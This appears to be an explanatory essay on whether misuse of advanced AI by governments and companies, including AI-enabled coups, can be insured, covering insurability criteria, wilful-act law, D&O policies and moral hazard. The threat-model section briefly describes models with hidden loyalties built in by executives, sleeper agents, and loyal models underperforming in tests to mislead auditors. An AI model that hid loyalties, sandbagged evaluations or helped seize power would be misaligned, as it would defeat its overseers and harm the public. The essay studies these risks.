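# Insuring against the misuse of advanced AI by states and powerful firms

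## What the risk is and when a risk can be insured

In insurance, many people or firms each pay a small, certain sum so that the few who suffer a loss receive money to repair it. It normally covers losses that the buyer neither wants nor chooses, such as fires, shipwrecks and burglaries. The misuse of advanced AI by governments and powerful companies fits this pattern badly because the harm is deliberate, the damage could be enormous, and the organisation with the most reason to buy a policy may also be the one that causes the loss. Whether an insurer could cover any part of it depends on what goes wrong, who suffers the loss and who holds the policy.

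### The threat

The gravest case is an AI-enabled seizure of power, in which a small group uses advanced AI to take or keep control of a state without legitimate authority. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the AI strategy research institute Forethought, describes how this could happen. Rulers, even dictators, have always depended on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. Coups are rare in mature democracies largely because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to do the same. The paper argues that if AI systems could do all of these people's jobs, a small group would no longer need their cooperation to take or keep power.

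The simplest route to misuse is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. Suppose an army rushes to buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. Engineers train the machines to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. Later, the head of state gives an illegal order and the machines carry it out.

An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the institution that runs it while working for someone else. Forethought thinks this is most likely to begin inside an AI company. For example, a chief executive who has replaced most of the research staff with obedient AI systems could tell them to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation would build it into the one after, and descendants of those models would eventually control military equipment, having passed every test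 the army set. Researchers have already made small demonstrations of "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them.

Exclusive access to powerful AI could help a small group seize power even if the army and civil service used no AI. Few companies can afford to train the best models, they use new ones internally for months before releasing them, and senior people could demand versions without safeguards. A handful of executives or officials might then have far better help than anyone else with weapons design, hacking and political strategy. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening, so the group would not have to defeat a whole army.

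In April 2025 Forethought judged that all three routes required AI far more capable than any that existed then. AI has since moved closer to that level. In 2026 Anthropic, a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models), did not release its Claude Mythos model to the public because it considered the model too dangerous. The forum post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* argued that such a model makes some routes more plausible, mainly because fewer people would need to cooperate to cause targeted disruption.

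According to Forethought, the most likely actors are the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, ranked AI companies just after authoritarian governments as a source of danger. In the same essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he said that the companies' governance "deserves a lot of scrutiny".

Much misuse would fall short of a seizure of power. A government that uses AI to track, censor or prosecute its opponents commits an abuse of power, meaning that it uses authority it already holds in unlawful or oppressive ways. This may well be a more common danger than a seizure. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how civilian governments could lose control of the AI they depend on, notes from political science that democracies now erode more often through leaders who enlarge their own powers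 than through classic coups. Hadshar, in a December 2025 interview with Qureshi, also pointed to gradual ways a small elite could end up in control. Gradual change is awkward to insure because most policies pay for an event within a stated period, and a slow accumulation of power has no obvious date of loss.

### Three kinds of loss

Some of the harm would fall on identifiable people and firms. For example, a regime might jail a journalist, officials might seize a factory, or a plotters' attack on the network might shut down a hospital's computers. An insurer or a court can estimate such losses from medical bills, lost earnings or the value of a building.

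Damage to a whole economy is harder to insure. If investors flee, the currency collapses and trade stops, nearly every household and business loses money at the same time. Economists can estimate the total loss in money, but most of it belongs to no single policyholder, and it could far exceed any insurer's capital.

Citizens could also lose self-government, meaning they could no longer remove their rulers or challenge them in court. Forethought warns that this might be permanent. A new ruler could replace even close allies with AI systems and stay in power indefinitely, and a ruler who took over the country with the most advanced AI might go on to dominate other countries. This loss has no agreed price. A contract could name a sum, as life insurance does for a death, but that sum would depend on how much cover the buyer chose, not on what citizens had lost, and paying it would not restore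 their vote.

### How an insurance contract works

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 firms each face a 1 per cent chance in any year of a computer break-in that costs $2.1 million. Each buys a policy with a deductible of $100,000, the part of a loss that the firm bears itself, and a limit of $5 million, the most the insurer will pay above the deductible. A firm that suffers the break-in receives $2 million. If the loss were $8.1 million, the firm would receive $5 million and bear the other $3.1 million.

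The insurer expects ten claims a year, or $20 million, which comes to $20,000 per firm. It has to charge more than that because the premium, the price of the policy, also has to cover expenses and a safety margin in case claims run high or the estimate is wrong (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015, *Insurability of Cyber Risk*). If the margin and the expenses come to $4,000 each, the premium is $28,000.

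An insurer's claims become more predictable as it covers more firms. With 1,000 firms, the number of claims typically varies by about three either side of ten, or 31 per cent. With 100,000 firms, it would vary by about 31 either side of 1,000, or 3 per cent. An insurer's business is to take on other people's uncertainty, yet it usually becomes steadier as it accepts more, which Berliner (1984) called the insurance company's paradox in *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability*. An insurer can also buy insurance of its own, known as reinsurance. The insurer with 1,000 firms might pay a reinsurer to meet every claim after the fifteenth, which would be needed in about one year out of twenty.

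This arithmetic assumes that a break-in at one firm has no bearing on break-ins at others. If instead there were a 1 per cent chance each year that a single flaw would hit all 1,000 firms together, and no chance that it would hit any of them separately, the expected cost would still be $20 million a year. But the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owe $2 billion in the other, against premiums of $28 million. A seizure of power looks much more like this shared loss than like a series of unrelated break-ins.

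The policies in the example are first-party cover, which pays for the buyer's own losses. Liability cover pays people the buyer is legally required to compensate. Cyber insurers sell both. Biener and colleagues list lost profits and the cost of restoring data under first-party cover, and what a firm owes when it fails to keep other people's information confidential under liability cover. If a new regime froze a business's bank accounts, the business would want first-party cover. A company whose AI had picked out the accounts would want liability cover, but would need it only if someone could still sue.

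### Berliner's nine criteria

Insurers have a standard checklist for deciding whether a risk is insurable. Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published it in 1982, and Biener and colleagues summarize it. The first five criteria are actuarial, the next two concern the market and the last two concern society.

| Criterion | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses strike by chance, independently of one another, and the insurer can estimate how likely they are |
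| Maximum possible loss | The worst single event would not ruin the insurer |
| Average loss | A typical claim is moderate in size |
| Loss frequency | Losses happen often enough each year to give the insurer something to count |
| Information asymmetry | Buyers do not know or control too much that the insurer cannot see |
| Premium | The price covers the insurer's costs and buyers can afford it |
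| Limits | The most the insurer will pay is enough to satisfy buyers |
| Public policy | The cover fits society's values and gives nobody a reason to commit a crime |
| Legal restrictions | The law permits the cover and is stable enough to rely on |

The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, applied the list to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, code and the like. The result was poor. By the count in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, generative AI failed three criteria outright, was under strain on five and passed one comfortably. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, the Geneva Association's own summary, name the three that stand out as maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. (One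 passage in the CSIS paper lists loss frequency in place of average loss, which contradicts the paper's own detailed discussion.)

The cases that CSIS collected show that this risk fails the average-loss criterion. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars after a chatbot confidently gave a false answer, while the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to a deepfake of its executives. With losses this far apart, an underwriter has no typical claim from which to set a price.

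The Geneva Association calls its ratings subjective and offers them as a basis for discussion. It looked only at risks to commercial enterprises, such as wrong answers, copyright claims and data leaks, and left societal risks such as election deepfakes for separate study. A coup is well outside that scope. Insurers may still cover a risk that fails a criterion, since the same work describes several AI policies already on the market. The ratings are best read as a guide to what makes ordinary commercial AI risks hard to insure, and they do not account for intent to do harm.

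### What deliberate misuse puts in doubt

Deliberate misuse of AI most obviously conflicts with the requirement that an insurable loss be random. Berliner describes insurance as relief from random blows that the insured person cannot control, and people who plot to misuse AI control what they do. Insurance lawyers call this requirement fortuity, meaning that the loss must be accidental from the insured's point of view. Of the 994 computer-related losses that Biener and colleagues took from a database of corporate losses, 903 came from the actions of people, a category that includes hacking and theft as well as honest mistakes. Insurers still sell cover against hacking because the firm that buys the policy did not do the hacking, so the loss is accidental from its point of view.

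Insurers would find it harder than usual to get accurate information, because anyone planning this kind of misuse would try to hide it. A chief executive who could hide a model's secret loyalty from a military auditor could also hide it from an insurer's inspector. Forethought adds that insiders might instruct a secretly loyal model to underperform in tests, so that outsiders misjudge what it can do. Moral hazard, which arises when people have less reason to prevent a loss because someone else pays for it, is extreme when the buyer can choose to cause the loss.

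An underwriter has little basis for estimating the frequency or size of losses. No insurance claim for an AI-enabled seizure of power is known, so there is no claims record from which to calculate a premium, and the potential loss has no clear upper bound. A cautious insurer would charge a high premium and set a low coverage limit, which would make both market criteria harder to meet as well.

The two social criteria concern public policy and law. Biener and colleagues include under public policy the rule that insurance must not create an incentive for crime. Eling, Jia and Wang, in *Insights*, raise a milder worry, that insurance might inadvertently enable reckless use of AI. The legal criterion poses a problem that does not arise when insuring against fire or theft. A policyholder relies on courts to enforce the contract, but a group that seizes a state may replace the judges or rewrite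 the law, which could leave the policyholder with no way to collect.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It concludes that intentional acts are an old problem that insurers have long known how to exclude, and that the new problem is the failure of a single AI model on which thousands of insured firms rely. However, its example of an intentional act is a company that lies to investors about its use of AI. A seizure of power could be intentional and also cause many losses at once, and refusing to pay the perpetrator would do nothing for the many victims.

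### Who would buy the cover

Whether the risk meets the criteria depends on who is buying the insurance. A wrongdoer chooses the loss and meets almost none of them. The Geneva Association remarks that bad actors do not usually buy insurance, while the businesses they attack can and do.

The wrongdoer's employer is a less clear case. A company may be innocent of what one rogue engineer does with its models. But if the rogue is the chief executive, and the board knew or did not ask, it is hard to say whose point of view decides whether the loss was an accident.

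An AI supplier might sell a model in good faith to a ministry that later uses it against the public. The supplier would want liability cover, but insurers already offer little of it for much milder AI risks. CSIS reports that OpenAI has secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Many American insurers are seeking permission to exclude AI losses from standard business policies. Suppliers also protect themselves by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the fees paid over the previous twelve months, except for intellectual property claims, so a customer with a larger loss must cover the rest from other sources.

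That leaves the victim, who has the strongest case for ordinary insurance. A coup is as accidental as a fire to a newspaper that the new regime shuts down. But the newspaper's insurer might be unable to pay if half the businesses in the country claimed in the same week, and the regime might block the payment.

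## Deliberate wrongdoing and who can still be covered

A warehouse owner who burns down their own building cannot collect on the fire policy. The fire was not an accident from the owner's point of view, so the claim fails the fortuity test. Most courts would also refuse, on grounds of public policy, to enforce an insurer's promise to pay for arson, because doing so would reward a crime. An insurer and its customer cannot agree to set public policy aside, although they can agree on a generous definition of an accident. If a night watchman had burned down the warehouse against the owner's wishes, neither objection would usually stop the owner from collecting.

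With AI the facts are rarely so clear, since a company may choose to release a model without wanting what follows.

### When an act counts as wilful

California has put the public-policy rule into a statute. Under section 533 of its insurance code, available in FindLaw's *California Code, Insurance Code*, an insurer is not liable for any loss caused by the insured's "wilful act". The insurer must still pay for losses caused by the negligence of the insured or the insured's agents. California courts read this rule into every policy, whatever its wording.

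The California Supreme Court's *J. C. Penney Casualty Ins. Co. v. M. K.* (1991) shows how the rule works and how it can leave victims without an insurance payout. A man whose home insurance included liability cover had sexually abused a neighbour's five-year-old daughter. Before trial the family dropped every claim of intentional harm and argued only that he had been negligent, and he testified that he had not meant to hurt the child. A court ordered him to pay the girl and her mother $500,000. The Supreme Court decided that nobody can commit this act without intending the harm, so the insurer owed nothing.

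A leader who took over a state might similarly claim to have meant only to restore order. No court is known to have ruled on such a claim, but a court would probably reject it by the same reasoning, since it is hard to overthrow a government unintentionally or without harming the people it represents.

The judgment left negligent and even reckless acts insurable. A developer could therefore buy cover in California for the consequences of neglecting its models' security, although its contract might be stricter than the statute. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, notes that insurers can refuse a claim if the policyholder broke the contract's terms, for instance through gross negligence or recklessness.

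The hardest cases involve a deliberate business decision that turns out badly. Thousands of lawsuits accuse Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, of designing its platforms to addict children, but its liability policies covered only accidents. In *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram, LLC* (2026), a Delaware Superior Court judge applied California law. The judge first checked whether the lawsuits described anything other than deliberate conduct, then looked for a separate, unforeseen event that might have caused the damage.

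Meta lost on both points, as Insurance Law Alert's *Delaware Court Holds That Insurers Have No Duty To Defend* (2026) explains. It had deliberately designed its platforms to keep people using them, and addiction was a foreseeable result even if Meta did not want it. The insurers therefore did not have to pay for Meta's defence, even though many of the lawsuits accused the company of negligence.

This could matter a great deal to frontier AI developers because they publish assessments of how people might misuse their models. An insurer could cite such an assessment as proof that the developer foresaw the harm and released the model anyway.

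But the Meta case may be a poor guide to misuse by outsiders. It is a trial court ruling that settles only who pays for lawyers, and the lawsuits blame the product's design. Meta cited an earlier California case in which a sexual assault by an employee counted as an unexpected consequence of hiring that person. A stranger's use of a model to harm the public might also count as unexpected. But Meta's argument that it could not have foreseen what its users would post failed.

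The argument continues, although the same court denied Meta's request to reconsider in May 2026 (*Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC's Motion for Reargument*, 2026). Google has a similar dispute with the insurer AIG. *Google steers social media coverage dispute with AIG to California* (Santiago, 2026) reported that a Delaware court had paused AIG's case in favour of one that Google had filed in California 16 days earlier. The title of Law360's *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend* states the policyholders' objection. Almost everything a company sells results from a deliberate choice, and some harm from it is often foreseeable, so a broad reading of the ruling would leave liability insurance with little to cover.

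### How much depends on where the case is heard

In 2013 David Murdock, chief executive of the food company Dole, bought out its other shareholders at $13.50 a share. A Delaware court later found that he had used fraud to drive the price down and awarded those shareholders about $148 million, which Murdock paid in a settlement. Dole then settled a second lawsuit, in which former shareholders relied on the same findings. All its insurers contributed except RSUI, which refused to pay its $10 million share.

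The Delaware Supreme Court made RSUI pay. *Delaware Supreme Court Holds That Fraud Is Insurable Under D&O Policy* (Noreuil and Gill, 2021) reports that the judges found no public policy in Delaware against insuring a director's fraud. They noted that state law lets a company buy insurance for its directors even against liabilities that it could not lawfully reimburse. RSUI had asked the court to apply the law of California, where Dole had its headquarters, because section 533 might then have excused it from paying.

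OpenAI and Anthropic are also Delaware corporations with headquarters in California, so the same conflict between the two states' laws could arise over them. Directors' policies often include a clause applying whichever relevant state's law is most favourable to cover. But Murdock cheated shareholders over the price of a company, and Delaware's judges might rule differently on insuring an attempt to overthrow the government.

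American states also disagree about whether insurers may pay punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation in order to punish. If an insurer pays them, the wrongdoer escapes much of the punishment. The broker WTW's *Punitive damages* (2021) counted at least 26 states that allow insurers to pay even when the award punishes the policyholder's own conduct. California, New York, Florida and Illinois do not. The insurer Chubb (2017) counted about 23 states that generally allow insurers to pay and three (Ohio, West Virginia and Utah) that apparently forbid it altogether.

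Some states that forbid insurance for punitive damages make an exception when a company is being punished for an employee's wrong rather than its own. WTW gives Pennsylvania and Oklahoma as examples, and Newfront, another broker, counts eight such states in its guide *Navigating Punitive Damages*. In these states, a developer might therefore be able to insure against punitive damages for a rogue engineer's acts but not for a decision by its board.

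The 2009 version of California's code, as published on the legal website Justia, bars insurance for fines and restitution in any criminal case and in certain civil cases that public prosecutors bring.

Other countries start from much the same rule. Britain's Marine Insurance Act of 1906 frees the insurer from paying for losses caused by the policyholder's wilful misconduct. The French insurance code does the same for intentional fault, but it also requires liability insurers to cover harm done by people for whom the policyholder is legally responsible, however serious their fault.

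### Cover that lasts until a final judgment

Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance pays for claims against the people who run a company. These policies exclude fraud and other deliberate wrongdoing, but typically only once a court has established it in a final judgment. Murdock's exclusion failed because the parties had settled before any final finding of fraud, as the law firm White and Williams explains in *The Delaware Supreme Court's Murdock Coverage Ruling is a Challenge*.

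Until such a judgment, the insurer normally pays the accused person's lawyers. This helps the guilty too, but anyone can make an accusation, and an innocent director needs a lawyer before the verdict. A chief executive arrested after a failed plot might therefore keep this cover through the trial and lose it only when the last appeal fails.

If the plot succeeded, the exclusion might never take effect, because the new ruler would control the courts that could issue the judgment it requires. But the ruler would have little need for the policy, since nobody could safely sue.

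Paying the plotter's lawyers can also leave less cover for everyone else on the policy. Under many contracts, legal fees come out of the same sum that pays damages and settlements, as the research memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* points out. If a company's directors share $100 million of cover and the chief executive's defence uses $60 million, the innocent directors have $40 million left for their own lawyers and any settlement. Partly for this reason, companies can buy a further layer of cover for directors alone.

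In California the promise to pay until judgment is less secure. Hasan, in *Alleged Willful Conduct Enough to Bar Coverage Under California Insurance Code*, describes a 2023 case in which United Talent Agency claimed on its management liability policy after being sued for deliberately interfering with contracts. A federal court held that this accusation could only describe a wilful act, so section 533 ruled out cover without a verdict. The agency also lost cover for the other accusations because they were closely connected to the first.

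An insurer that is unsure whether a policy covers a claim can pay for the defence while reserving the right to refuse to pay any settlement or damages. J. C. Penney's insurer did this, and so did Meta's insurers for some of the claims by individuals. In California, an insurer that later proves it never owed a defence may be able to recover what it spent on one.

### When a leader's intent becomes the company's

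A company can only act through people, so a court has to decide whose intentions count as the company's. American courts generally attribute to a company what its senior officers do and know in the course of their work. They make an exception for an officer who acts entirely against the company's interests, such as a finance director who empties its bank account. That exception is much weaker when the officer dominates the company so completely that there is no independent person in it for the officer to deceive.

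In *Century-National Ins. v. Garcia* (2011), the California Supreme Court mentions an older case in which a company claimed on its insurance after two shareholders, one current and one former, set a fire. The main issue was whether the company was effectively separate from the arsonists.

If a chief executive led a plot, it would be hard to say whether they had betrayed the company. Using its models, computers and staff for the plot looks like a betrayal, but the company might do very well under a ruler it had helped to install, so the plot might not be entirely against its interests. The company's argument that it was betrayed would be strongest if the chief executive had deceived an independent board that could have dismissed them. It would be much weaker if the chief executive were a founder who controlled most of the votes and picked the directors.

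Attribution is less of a problem with an ordinary employee. If an engineer hides a backdoor (a secret way to control a model) without anyone senior knowing, the intent normally remains the engineer's. The company may still have to compensate the victims, but it can usually insure against that.

Fidelity insurance, now often sold as part of a crime policy, pays employers for theft by dishonest staff, but it would probably pay little here. Standard policies cover the direct loss of money, securities and physical property, and often exclude computer programs and data. An engineer who altered a model might have taken nothing that the policy covers, and the cost of finding the backdoor and retraining the model would usually be an indirect loss. The employer would need liability cover for harm to outsiders.

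A chief executive's plot would fit fidelity policies even less well. These policies treat the employer as the victim, so insurers commonly exclude dishonesty by the business's owners. A hired chief executive who answers to a board may count as an employee, while a controlling founder may not. Cover for a particular person also usually ends once someone at the company outside the scheme learns of that person's dishonesty. A board that had caught its chief executive in an earlier fraud and kept quiet could lose the protection before the plot began.

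Leung and colleagues include crime and D&O policies among six older kinds of insurance that might cover AI losses their drafters did not have in mind. However, the analysis is based mainly on insurers' public statements, and the outcome of a dispute would depend on the wording of the contract.

### Innocent people on a guilty person's policy

The parents in *Century-National* lost part of their home when their adult son set fire to his bedroom. The policy covering all three excluded intentional acts by "any insured". In California that wording normally bars cover for everyone on the policy, while an exclusion for acts of "the insured" bars it only for the wrongdoer. The parents still won, because the minimum terms state law sets for fire insurance protect innocent people who share a policy with an arsonist. The judges added that their decision did not necessarily apply to other kinds of insurance.

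Directors therefore rely on the severability clause that D&O policies usually contain, which requires the insurer to judge each insured person separately. An exclusion for fraud then removes cover from the director who committed it but not from colleagues who knew nothing about it. Those colleagues might still be sued for failing to supervise the chief executive, but that kind of carelessness is insurable.

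Severability also matters when a company applies for insurance, because someone senior signs a form stating what the company knows about possible claims. If the chief executive signs it while hiding a plot, the insurer may try to cancel the whole policy for deceit. A strong severability clause stops the insurer from holding the lie against directors who did not know. It often gives the company less protection, because many policies treat the knowledge of the chief executive and the finance director as the company's.

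### Four scenarios

The table applies these rules to a frontier AI developer and to the cloud company that supplies its computers. "Yes" means the rules on deliberate wrongdoing permit cover, though an insurer might still decline to sell it or exclude AI from the policy.

| Scenario | Wrongdoer | AI developer | Developer's innocent directors | Cloud supplier | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's chief executive leads a plot | No, because the act is wilful. Legal fees possibly, until a final judgment | Doubtful, because the chief executive's intent may count as the company's | Yes, with a severability clause | Yes, if it knew nothing of the plot | Yes, under their own policies. The developer's insurer may owe them nothing |
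| A rogue employee hides a backdoor | No, because the act is wilful | Probably, because the intent is normally the employee's alone | Yes, including for careless supervision | Yes, if it knew nothing | Yes, under their own policies and perhaps through the developer's liability cover |
| A government abuses a model it has licensed | Generally no | Possibly, if it sold in good faith and could not foresee the abuse | Yes, if the claim is that they were careless | Possibly, and its link to the harm is weaker | Only if their policies cover acts of their own government |
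| A foreign state steals a model | No, because the act is wilful | Probably, because it did not choose the theft, unless a war exclusion applies | Yes, including for careless security | Probably, unless a war exclusion applies | Yes, unless a war exclusion applies |

A developer's coverage is most uncertain when a government abuses its model. If a developer sold translation software to a health ministry and the secret police took it over, the developer could plausibly call the result an accident. It would struggle to do so if it had built a system for identifying protesters and sold it to a government known for jailing them. Even if the developer didn't want anyone jailed, after the Meta ruling an insurer could argue that the sale was deliberate and the result foreseeable.

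Even an innocent developer might owe more than it could insure. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reported that Anthropic had warned prospective shareholders that a catastrophic incident could exceed the insurance market's capacity. The company also disclosed that it had promised to reimburse some other parties' losses without limit, and that its directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance was becoming more expensive. Insurance had not fully covered its copyright settlement, which suggests that insurers paid part of it, although CSIS had described the money as the company's own.

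The rules on wilful acts generally prevent people who set out to do harm from insuring against the consequences. The exceptions are legal fees before judgment, fraud settlements in Delaware, punitive damages in about half of American states and some police liability policies that cover intentional acts. Everyone else can generally insure risks of their own making. Companies routinely insure against the negligence of their own staff, and a director can be covered for failing to notice a colleague's crime. Insurers do sometimes argue that a customer brought a loss on itself even when it did not cause the loss directly, as a US government agency did when it blamed ITT's own misconduct for the company's losses in Chile.

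Denying cover to the wrongdoer can leave the victims worse off. In the J. C. Penney case, the family held a $500,000 judgment against a man in prison but could not collect it from his insurer. The victims of a chief executive's plot could be in the same position if the company went bankrupt and its insurers successfully argued that the plot was the company's own act. The victims' own insurance would then matter most, since the loss was an accident from their point of view.

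## Moral hazard and adverse selection when the buyer controls the loss

The law may let an innocent AI company insure against misuse by its staff, but an insurer still has reasons to hesitate. One is moral hazard, because a company with cover has less reason to watch its staff. Another is adverse selection, because the companies keenest to buy may be those with the most to hide.

*Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* (Parra and Winter 2023) distinguishes moral hazard from adverse selection by timing. Moral hazard comes from what the buyer does, unseen, after signing the contract, and adverse selection from what the buyer already knows when signing. The same plot can create both problems. If a chief executive signs a policy in January and starts plotting in March, the insurer has a moral hazard problem. When the policy comes up for renewal the following January, the insurer has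 an adverse selection problem, because the buyer knows about the plot and the insurer doesn't.

### Why an insured company takes less care

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI company faces a 2 per cent chance each year that someone will misuse its models and leave it owing $10 billion, which it can afford to pay. Spending $30 million a year on security would cut the chance to 1 per cent. Without insurance, that spending lowers the company's expected annual loss from $200 million to $100 million, so it is well worth the money.

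Suppose an insurer covers the whole loss for a premium that stays the same however careful the company is. Spending $30 million on precautions no longer saves the company anything, so it stops. The insurer expects this and charges $200 million. Both sides would have preferred a careful company and a lower premium, but the insurer can't see whether the company keeps a promise to be careful.

A deductible restores part of the incentive. Care reduces the chance of paying the deductible by one percentage point, so it saves the company, on average, 1 per cent of the deductible each year. That saving exceeds the $30 million cost of care only if the deductible is above $3 billion. In general, the deductible must exceed the cost of care divided by the reduction in risk.

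The table shows the company's average yearly cost, including the premium, any spending on care and its own share of losses. It leaves out the insurer's expenses and profit.

| Contract | Cost with care | Cost without care | Does the company take care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $130 million | $200 million | Yes |
| Full cover for a flat $200 million | $230 million | $200 million | No |
| $4 billion deductible for a flat $60 million | $130 million | $140 million | Yes |
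| Full cover for $100 million with care or $200 million without | $130 million | $200 million | Yes |

The last contract is the best for the company because it removes all the risk at no extra cost, but it works only if the insurer can check the company's security. Shavell (1979), in *On Moral Hazard and Insurance*, analysed care that the insurer can observe separately from care that it cannot. Parra and Winter show that when the insurer cannot observe care, full cover is never the best contract, but some cover is always better than none. A fully insured buyer who takes back a little of the risk is barely worse off and gains a reason to be careful. A little cover makes an uninsured buyer noticeably better off, while the resulting drop in care costs the insurer very little.

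Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved that a deductible alone is the best arrangement if care affects only the chance of an accident and the insurer is indifferent to risk. But some precautions, such as a way to shut down a misused model quickly, limit the damage. Once losses pass a $4 billion deductible, an insured company has no financial reason to stop them growing until they reach the policy's limit. Parra and Winter find that when care affects only the size of a loss, the best contract covers small losses in full and leaves the buyer a share of large ones. A company that bore 40 per cent of every loss would pay $4 billion of a $10 billion loss, the same as under the deductible, but it would save 40 cents for every dollar of damage it prevented.

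Making the buyer of liability insurance share the loss can give the insurer less reason to fight claims, because it has less at stake. Danzon (1985), in *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice*, gave this as one reason why doctors typically had almost complete cover, although theory predicted that they would bear part of each claim. The other reason was that courts sometimes misjudge negligence, so even careful doctors want cover. An AI company with a $4 billion deductible could have to defend most lawsuits with little help from its insurer.

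At present, moral hazard from insurance is probably small for the largest developers. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the size of the hazard depends mainly on how much the policy will pay. If the company in the example had only the $300 million of cover that OpenAI has reportedly secured, taking care would still save it $97 million a year. The incentive would be weaker if the company could not pay the remaining $9.7 billion, but its inability to pay would weaken the incentive even without insurance.

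### Why a deductible does not stop a plotter

Insurance theory already allows for buyers who might cause their own losses. Parra and Winter limit the payout to the size of the loss because an owner who could collect more than a building was worth would profit from burning it down. This limit works against arson for profit because the gain comes from the insurer. But someone who uses a company's AI to take over a country gains power, and no change to the policy can reduce that gain.

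The deductible also falls mostly on the wrong people. A chief executive who owns 5 per cent of the company would bear $200 million of a $4 billion deductible, and the other shareholders would bear the rest. An official who misuses a government's AI would lose even less, since taxpayers would pay. If the plot succeeds, there may never be a claim, in which case no one pays the deductible.

The law generally bars insurance cover for wilful acts. This is like setting a deductible of 100 per cent, and it fails to deter a plotter for much the same reasons that a smaller deductible does. But insurance is unlikely to motivate someone who wants to rule a country, and cover matters more for its effect on the people who could have stopped them.

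A penalty can still deter a plotter who weighs up the odds, if

chance of punishment × penalty > chance of success × gain.

Suppose a plot has a 20 per cent chance of success and a 40 per cent chance of ending in punishment, and that otherwise the plotter gives up unnoticed. If the plotter values power at $50 billion, a penalty must feel worse than losing $25 billion to deter them. A plotter with a fortune of $5 billion cannot pay that, so a fine would not be enough, but a long prison sentence might be. Now suppose better checks raise the chance of punishment to 75 per cent and cut the chance of success to 5 per cent. The necessary penalty falls to about $3.3 billion, which this plotter could pay. However, few plotters could put a price on power, and a fanatic might accept any penalty.

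Holmstrom points out that even very rare checks can be enough if they reveal exactly what someone did and the penalty can be high. That might work for an employee who steals from the company, since a court can still punish a theft discovered years later. It would not work for a successful coup, because the courts could no longer punish the people responsible. An insurer often saves money by investigating only after a large loss, but to guard against a coup it has to check while somebody can still act on what it finds.

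A deductible can still influence the rest of the company. An independent board that might have to pay $4 billion after a rogue engineer's plot has good reason to spend $30 million on security and to restrict what its chief executive can do alone. But a chief executive who controls the board decides how much the company spends on oversight, despite being the person it most needs to oversee.

### Why safe buyers may leave

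Suppose next that companies differ in ways that only they can see. Ninety per cent of them have a 1 per cent chance of suffering the same $10 billion loss in a year, while the other 10 per cent have an 11 per cent chance, perhaps because their leaders are exempt from the security rules. An insurer that could tell them apart would charge the safe companies $100 million and the risky ones $1.1 billion. If it can't, it has to charge everyone the average, $200 million.

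The safe companies are willing to pay up to $150 million, which is $50 million more than they cost to insure, because they would rather not carry the risk. When the premium is $200 million, they drop out. Only the risky companies remain, and the premium rises to $1.1 billion. The safe companies now have no insurance, even though a price between $100 million and $150 million would have left both them and an insurer better off.

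*Selection in Insurance Markets* (Einav and Finkelstein 2011) analyses this kind of market, in which insurers all sell the same policy and compete only on price. If insurers keep setting next year's premium from last year's claims, customers can leave in stages until nobody is left. This is called a death spiral, and it happened to a health plan for Harvard University's employees. It is not inevitable, because if only 5 per cent of the companies in the example were risky, the average premium would be $150 million and the safe ones could stay. Researchers have found adverse selection in some insurance markets and not in others.

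Insurers can also vary the amount of cover they sell. Rothschild and Stiglitz's *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976) showed that no policy bought by both safe and risky customers can then last, because a rival can always attract only the safe ones by offering slightly less cover at a lower price. If the market settles at all, risky customers buy full cover at a high price and safe customers buy partial cover at a low one.

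For example, insurers might sell $10 billion of cover for $1.1 billion and $2.5 billion of cover for $25 million. A risky company that chose the smaller policy would come out $250 million a year ahead on average, but it would have an 11 per cent chance of losing the other $7.5 billion. If it would pay more than $250 million to avoid that risk, it buys the larger policy. Safe companies buy the smaller policy and leave three-quarters of the loss uninsured, because insurers can offer them the lower rate only on a policy that risky companies would refuse.

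Even this arrangement can break down when few customers are risky. An insurer can then win over everyone with a single shared policy, but a rival can undercut it by attracting only the safe customers, so the market never settles. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko later revised the model to let insurers and customers choose what information to disclose, and found that a stable outcome always exists and includes a shared policy. How badly a market suffers therefore depends a good deal on what insurers can learn about each other's customers.

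Rothschild and Stiglitz limited their model to risks that an insurer can spread across many customers, and gave nuclear war as an example of a risk that an insurer can't spread. The model is therefore a better guide to lawsuits against individual AI companies than to a seizure of power.

The usual account of adverse selection assumes that riskier buyers want more insurance, which may be wrong here. A chief executive who plans to misuse AI and expects to succeed has little use for a policy that pays only if the plan fails, and would rather not answer an underwriter's questions. Trout adds that overconfident technology founders tend to buy less insurance than they should. Einav and Finkelstein describe markets with this pattern, called advantageous selection, in which the safer people buy the insurance. An insurer would welcome such customers, but it would not inspect the companies that most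 need inspection, because they would not buy its policies.

### What an underwriter can check

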